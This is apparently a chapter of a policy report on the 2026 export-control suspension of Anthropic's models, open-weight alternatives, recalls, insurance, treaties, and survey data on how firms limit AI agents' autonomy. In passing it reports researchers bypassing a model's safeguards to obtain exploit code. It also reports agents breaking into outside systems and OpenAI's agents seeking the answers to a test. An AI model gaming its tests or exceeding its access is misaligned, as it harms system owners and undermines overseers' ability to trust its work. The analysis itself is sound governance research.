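Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, the White House worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5's abilities.

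The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its older ones online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

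Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them could write the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed very little danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Some observers suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge, since it had been fighting with Anthropic over military contracts for months.

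The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

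On June 26 the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Users regained access to both models on July 1.

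Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to major new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The dispute ended with use continuing under the new guardrails.

The government may not need to issue an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework that officials completed in August as "voluntary" in name only. A government that can delay each new model by asking has considerable power over suppliers, at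 least while they want its goodwill.

The June case shows that a supplier can withdraw a model worldwide in hours. It is weaker evidence about the response to a visible failure, because nobody had reported any harm and no agent had acted on its own. The government was mainly concerned about what people might do with the model. When agents did break into outside systems that summer, the government did not use the same power.

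Export controls are also poorly suited to halting AI within the United States. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, so the same letter might have much less effect next time.

### What users did without the models

Most users could switch to another model. The Next Web reports that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 had to go back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant the same day but kept the other Claude models.

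*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Total traffic rose from about 29 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 32 trillion two weeks later. Over those two weeks, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, and its traffic shrank by about 5%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, quickly took 6.7% of the market.

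The analysis concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. That may be right, but MiniMax, a Chinese company under no such order, lost even more, falling from 15.6% to 11.3%. A popular new model takes users from all its competitors, whether or not they are under an order. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so their behavior is poor evidence of what a hospital would do.

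More importantly, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any company could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would cause far more trouble. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that a firm's software suppliers may have built products on a withdrawn model. The firm could then lose an agent even if it had never dealt with the company that received the order.

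### What an order cannot reach

A US order applies most directly to American companies and the models they still control. It does not stop a foreign company from offering its own model, and an order against the newest models leaves older ones running. No one can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

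How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, then had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, which require a long series of steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons by a research group that tracks AI progress:

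| Source and date | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. One reason is a crackdown on distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If closed models vanished, open models would also lose those answers and might improve more slowly.

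Even so, withdrawing every closed model would set users back by months rather than end their use of AI. A firm whose agents worked well enough in the spring of 2026 could probably find an open model to run them by the end of the year. The firm might also save money. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

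Each order could also make the next one less effective. Gordon found analysts predicting that companies and governments would look for models that Washington could not switch off. South Korea was already funding a competition to develop its own models. If enough users keep a foreign or open model in reserve, a US order will inconvenience them without stopping them.

Open-weight models still need computers to run on, and most firms rent theirs, so a government could order cloud companies to stop hosting a particular model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Cloud hosting is a plausible chokepoint for large businesses, but a hosting ban would not affect anyone who has suitable hardware of their own.

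China's government could also stop its companies from publishing new models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for "security and controllability". Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. A disaster involving a Chinese open model might lead it to decide, but a ban on new releases would not remove the copies already in circulation.

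### Recalls, insurance and purchasing rules

Some governments can use laws other than export law to seek a recall. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a company that refuses, but the Act applies only to the EU market. A recall also need not stop a system's use for long. Waymo, for example, updated its cars' software and kept them on the road.

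Liability works more slowly, because a court case can take years and by then most adopters will have made up their minds. A revised EU directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, holds software makers liable for injuries and property damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. That gives suppliers a reason to add safeguards, or to withdraw an agent that keeps hurting people. Customers who face losing access, as the Canadian employees did, can also go to court to keep a model.

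Insurers can act much faster because they can rewrite a policy at its next renewal. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Insurers particularly fear one faulty model causing losses at thousands of customers at once. A firm that could not insure its agents might well switch them off, especially if its lenders required cover.

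If insurers halt a technology by withdrawing cover, governments that want it to continue can provide the cover themselves. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they were cutting cover for damage to others from war and terrorism. Many airlines could not fly without it, so the United States, Britain and other governments provided it, and the planes kept flying. Governments would have less reason to rescue an AI customer-service agent than an airline, but they might rescue a bank's AI fraud detection.

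Public purchasing rules have already kept one AI company out of part of the market. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, so the government was punishing it for demanding more limits on AI. In March, the Pentagon barred defence contractors from using the models on government work. A later funding round still valued the company at $965 billion.

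Banning one supplier mostly helps its competitors. A rule that covers all suppliers could do more. For example, government agencies could buy only agents that need a person's approval to make payments. Suppliers might then offer the same controls to everyone, but private customers could leave them switched off.

### When disasters have led to treaties

No single government can stop AI everywhere, so a worldwide halt would need an agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, looked at past disasters to see when they produced one. It found that agreements were more likely under five conditions:

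- an established institution could bring countries together and draft a treaty
- the cause of the harm was clear
- the harm crossed borders
- governments had compatible interests
- a workable solution was ready

Chernobyl met all five. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Radioactivity is easy to trace, so the Soviet Union had to admit the accident. Contamination reached Scandinavia and Germany, which gave other governments a direct stake. The Soviet leadership was under pressure abroad and had begun to promote openness at home.

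When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers on its staff. The Soviet Union was a member, so the two sides in the Cold War could meet there without either having to accept an invitation from the other. Within five months of the accident, countries had negotiated two binding conventions, one on warning neighbours about a nuclear accident and the other on helping after one.

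Those conventions did not close any reactors. They are a good precedent for an AI treaty on reporting incidents, but a poor one for a halt. The other cases varied:

| Event | International result | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty, but a voluntary system of safety reviews | No harm abroad |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals responsible | A UN body had prepared the ground, and industry had replacements |
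| Covid-19 | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States or direct enforcement | Disputes over the virus's origin, and tension between the United States and China |

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to an international halt. It has cut the use of ozone-depleting substances by 98% from 1990 levels. Chemical companies fought regulation for ten years after scientists raised the alarm in 1974. The US manufacturer DuPont began to support regulation once it had profitable alternatives. AI companies have no comparable substitute for AI to sell, though they could sell agents with stricter controls.

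The Option Space selected well-documented cases often cited in AI debates, so its survey cannot show how often disasters lead to treaties. It also acknowledges that its conditions overlap. Fukushima is hard to fit into any simple checklist, because its cause was clear and the IAEA was in place, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan.

An AI disaster would easily meet the cross-border condition, since an agent on the internet can damage several countries in an afternoon. Establishing the cause would be harder unless the responsible company came forward, as OpenAI did. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, and negotiating a new institution during a crisis could take years.

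### Whether rivalry with China rules out a halt

Many people think the United States could not stop even if it wanted to, because China would continue and take the lead. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made this argument about the June restrictions, warning that they could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in foreign markets. On the first trading day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its share price rose more than 30%.

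The argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one. A country with a lead of four months or more would still be ahead after losing 19 days, but it would lose that lead if it stopped for two years and its rival did not. Rivalry can also be a reason to withdraw a model. Fear that China would get hold of Mythos 5 reportedly helped bring about the June order.

The argument also applies more easily to developing new models than to using existing ones. The United States could forbid agents to prescribe medicine without a doctor's approval and still train better models than China. It would lose some economic benefit, but the rule would not give a rival a military advantage.

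People who think an agreement is possible point out that enemies have reached them before. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. By the following August they had set up a hotline between their capitals and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They also both joined the Chernobyl conventions and the Montreal Protocol. Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Trump and Xi planned to discuss AI safety, so the subject is not taboo between their governments.

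The test ban also shows how limited such agreements can be. It covered only the tests that each country could detect from a distance and that spread fallout over everyone. Both countries kept testing underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections, and their arsenals kept growing.

An agreement to halt AI would likewise depend on what each side could check. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want countries to build an "off switch" before they need it, meaning the technology, laws and institutions to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt because it believes advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. But they argue that even people who see no need for a halt now should want the ability to impose one.

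Their plan relies heavily on monitoring specialised chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and a data centre that holds that many is hard to hide. Running a model that somebody has already downloaded takes far fewer. Rivals could therefore verify a ban on training stronger models much more easily than a ban on using the agents that companies already have.

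## Whether businesses cut their use of AI or only its freedom to act

The US government did not stop businesses from using AI agents after the break-ins of July 2026, so businesses could choose whether to give up AI or keep it and have a person approve more of what it did. More businesses were using AI in the autumn than in the spring. One small survey suggests that businesses also became much less willing to let agents act without approval, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on AI use.

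### How many businesses use AI

The best measure of AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. According to Willison, the bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business gets the question every twelve weeks.

The bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could answer no. It now asks about any business function, which raised the figures sharply, so they can't be compared with older ones. The second change, the switch to "Super Intelligence", came in October 2026. All the Census figures below date from between the two changes.

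The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 17% to 20% of businesses between December 2025 and early May 2026. The last figure in that period was 19.8%, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October for businesses of each size:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
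| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Businesses gave these answers between late July and mid-October, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. AI use was above 21% in every group, so the national share must have been too. Most US employers have fewer than five workers, which suggests a national figure of about 23%. Use among the largest businesses had been around 30% in February. A dip of a few weeks might not show in an average of six surveys, but a large and lasting fall would.

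It is harder to tell whether growth slowed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Starting from that figure, use grew by about 0.4 percentage points a month until late April, then by about 0.8 points a month until late August, the middle of Willison's twelve weeks. Growth seems to have sped up, but much of the later increase could have come in May and June, before anyone had heard of the break-ins.

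Between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses forecast that they would be using AI within six months. If actual use was about 23%, it reached the top of that range despite the break-ins. Better models might have pushed use higher still without the break-ins, so the break-ins could have deterred some new adopters. They cannot have deterred very many unless businesses had badly underestimated how much they would want AI.

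More businesses were also paying for AI. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks the share of its business customers that pay for an AI product each month, which reached 55.9% in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a steady rise since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census one, mainly because its customers are not typical of US businesses. The figure also leaves out free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody uses, so a firm that abandoned its agents in August might still appear as an adopter until its contract ran out.

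The payment data show no clear sign that customers punished OpenAI for the break-in. Its share of Ramp's customers had levelled off in late 2025, months before the break-in, while Anthropic's grew quickly in early 2026. More of Ramp's customers now pay Anthropic than any other supplier Ramp tracks.

### How many large companies use agents

General figures on AI could miss a fall in the use of agents, because a company that switched off its agents might keep its chatbots. The McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, published in August, covers agents, but McKinsey stopped collecting answers on June 8, so the survey can only describe firms before the break-ins.

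KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue every quarter. It sells advice on adopting AI, so it would benefit from the impression that everyone else is doing so. The 2025 figures below come from CIO Dive, and those for the first half of 2026 from KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). The last is from Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*:

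| Quarter | Companies deploying AI agents |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 11% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 33% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 40% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 62% |

The spring survey had only 204 respondents, so chance alone could move the result by six or seven points. Neither the dip in spring nor the rise in summer is strong evidence of a real change on its own. Blake also describes the 62% as companies "deploying or developing" agents, which may include some that had not yet put any into use. Still, the figure would almost certainly have fallen if many large companies had given up agents that summer.

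Nearly all of these figures count companies, so a company that switched off nine of its ten agents would still count as a user. Evidence on how heavily companies use agents is limited, but the share running several agents that work together rose from 18% in the second quarter to 25% in the third. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that in October nearly four in five chief executives still called AI spending a top investment priority for the next three years. Chief executives don't always spend what they plan to, but these plans suggest that they aren't preparing to give AI up.

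### Fewer firms plan to let agents work without approval

VentureBeat, a technology news site, regularly surveys companies on how they test their AI agents. One question is whether a company would let an agent change its code or systems "in production" (the live version that customers rely on) if the change had passed only automated tests. For example, if an agent rewrote part of an online shop's checkout page, the new code would go live as soon as it passed those tests, without an engineer reading and approving it first.

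*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that support for letting agents make changes without human approval fell sharply over the summer. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes without human review or were building systems to allow them within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

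The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the headline figures come from about 118 people. VentureBeat drew its respondents from its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part. The July survey used a different small group of volunteers, so comparing the two surveys can't show that any particular company changed its mind.

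The June survey helps to show what kind of change this was. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* gives its results for what appears to be all 157 respondents, including those without agents, so the August figures here also cover everyone:

| Changes without human review | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
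| No autonomous agents, unsure or other | About 12% | 18% |

Most of the fall was among firms still building towards allowing changes without review. Their share dropped by 13 points, while the share already allowing such changes dropped by seven. With samples this small, the seven-point drop could easily be chance, but the 13-point drop is less likely to be. Firms seem to have postponed giving agents more autonomy more often than they took away autonomy the agents already had. At many of these firms, people had presumably been making the decisions all along, so this was not strictly a retreat from autonomy.

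The question also covers only changes to software, and a company could become stricter about those while letting its agents answer more customers or pay more invoices on their own.

### Why firms might have become more cautious

A change in the mix of respondents cannot explain the fall. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one, but in both months they were more willing than average to drop human review, so their larger share should have raised overall support. Among these buyers alone, support fell from 88% to 61%.

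The July result was probably not an outlier either. If the 12% of June respondents who gave other answers all worked at organisations without agents, then 75% of the rest allowed changes without review or were building towards them, the same share as in July.

However, the August sample may have differed from July's in ways that VentureBeat did not report. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so the two samples may well have included different kinds of company, which is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the fall in support for autonomy.

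The break-ins could explain the respondents' views. The timing fits, since the first disclosures came in late July and early August, and anyone who read that OpenAI's agents had gone looking for the answers to a test had a new reason to doubt an agent that passes its tests. But VentureBeat did not ask respondents why they held their views, and Plumb says the data cannot establish the cause. Amodei's call for a slowdown cannot have influenced the answers, because it came in September, after the survey.

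Unease about agents was also growing before July. KPMG found that employee resistance to them rose from 5% in the first quarter of 2026 to 20% in the second, increasingly because of trust and ethical concerns. The break-ins may have strengthened doubts that many people already had.

Failures of firms' own AI are common. In June, half of VentureBeat's respondents said that an agent or other AI feature had passed their tests in the past year and then failed in front of a customer. A quarter said it had happened more than once. The share reporting such a failure was 49% in July and 61% in August, though the August figure covers only respondents whose organisations test AI before release.

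In July, the companies with such failures were the keenest to remove human review. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), an account by a customer experience consultancy, puts the share of these companies that wanted to do so at 85%. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* concludes that failures speed up the move to autonomy, even though the companies that had them trusted automated tests less.

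It is more likely that ambitious companies have both more failures and more plans to let AI act without human review. A company that releases 50 agents will see more failures than one that releases two, and it also has more to gain from skipping review. VentureBeat's June figures are consistent with this. Organisations with at least 2,500 employees were slightly more likely than smaller ones to be moving towards letting AI make changes without review (70% against 64%) and to have had a failure (54% against 48%). To find out how a failure affects a company's plans, someone would have to survey the same companies before and after it.

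Even so, the July result gives some reason to doubt that a company becomes cautious after its own accident. The harm in most of these cases was probably small, such as a wrong answer or a broken page, and the company kept whatever it had saved on reviewers.

Agents have turned out to be expensive. Blake reports that about 93% of the companies in KPMG's third-quarter survey went over their AI budgets. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, found that 21% of companies could not halt an agent's spending in real time. But cost is a poor explanation for more human approval, because companies have to pay reviewers too. A company that wanted to save money would more naturally run fewer agents, choose a cheaper model or cap each agent's spending.

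Cost affects whether businesses use AI more than how much freedom they give it, and cuts made because of cost could one day be mistaken for a backlash. The research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of unclear value and poor controls. If a disaster happened in early 2027 and cancellations followed, many of them might have happened anyway, just as US utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island.

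A change in the sample probably accounts for part of the fall in VentureBeat's figures. The break-ins are a plausible cause of the rest, and they fit the timing better than cost or firms' own failures do. But the evidence for this comes from a single month's survey, and another survey with a similar result would strengthen the case more than further argument about this one.

### Whether human approval will last

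Human approval had become common well before the break-ins. According to CIO Dive, the share of large companies putting people "in the loop" because they did not trust their agents rose from 45% to more than 60% between the second and third quarters of 2025. The share deploying agents rose from 33% to more than 40% over the same period. The parallel rise suggests that approval helps companies adopt agents they would otherwise avoid.

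By the end of 2025, KPMG found that 60% of large companies restricted agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers, published in June 2026 by the programmers' website Stack Overflow. The survey found that use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone. Companies were already restricting agents before the break-ins, which can at most have prolonged the practice.

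Many companies seem to regard human approval as temporary. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that 90% of organisations plan to pursue IT systems that run themselves, while 77% require human approval, so most respondents presumably want approval now but autonomy eventually. Riverbed, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing IT systems and has an interest in both numbers being high.

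A survey by Caylent, a cloud consulting company, found even less resistance in principle. In it, 98% of business leaders said they would let agents make production changes autonomously under specific conditions, and only 2% ruled it out whatever the safeguards (RCPmag, 2026). In VentureBeat's survey from the same month, August, 42% of firms with agents expected to keep human review.

Both results could be accurate, because Caylent asked what could ever be acceptable and VentureBeat asked what firms expected to do. A manager might accept autonomy from an agent that had made no mistakes in two years and still expect an engineer to check its work for a long time. Caylent also counts "security scanning and approval" among the safeguards leaders want. If that approval comes from a person, some of its 98% were not describing full autonomy. Caylent helps companies put AI into production, so it benefits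 if better safeguards are all that companies need to accept full autonomy.

Companies will probably stop requiring human approval for some tasks long before others. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), a VentureBeat analysis, argues that people cannot review millions of minor decisions, and that agents should earn autonomy according to how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that sorts documents could soon work alone, while one that moves money or deletes data would need repeated tests, a way to undo its actions and a person to handle hard cases. If companies follow this advice, they will keep human approval where a mistake could do serious harm, but agents will still make vastly more decisions alone than they do now.

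Later surveys could show whether firms have postponed their plans or are retreating. If they have only postponed them, the share working towards letting AI make changes without review should recover within a year or so, unless there is another scare. If they are retreating, the share that already allows such changes would keep falling.

### Whether reviewers really check

A company can require approval without getting much protection from it. Blake cites a report by Delinea, which sells tools for controlling access to computer systems. In it, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on what data their agents could reach, but companies often had no technical controls to enforce it. Without such controls, a written policy does not stop an agent that already has the credentials to reach the data.

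Companies seem to know that their AI controls are weak. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to gaps in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

Few companies could tell how well their reviewers caught mistakes. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their live agents were working, with measures such as speed, cost and error messages. An agent that quotes the wrong price produces no error message. Another 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right. A company that doesn't measure mistakes after an agent's work goes live can't know how many its reviewers missed.

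Reviewers may also have less time for each decision. When VentureBeat asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most over the next year, 31% of respondents chose human review in July and 30% in August, even though the share expecting to keep human approval had doubled. The question does not measure how much companies will spend, so some may be planning to spend much more on review. Others probably expect the same reviewers to handle everything the agents produce.

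Human approval quickly becomes difficult as agents produce more changes. Suppose five engineers each spend two hours a day reviewing agents' changes. If there are 60 changes a day, the engineers have ten minutes for each one. If there are 200, they have three minutes. The company could still truthfully tell VentureBeat that it had kept human approval throughout.

None of these surveys measured how many mistakes reviewers catch. A company could measure this by adding known mistakes to the review queue, as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. If the engineers caught only 12 out of 40, they would be stopping 30%, far short of the five in six that the invented firm needed from an approver.
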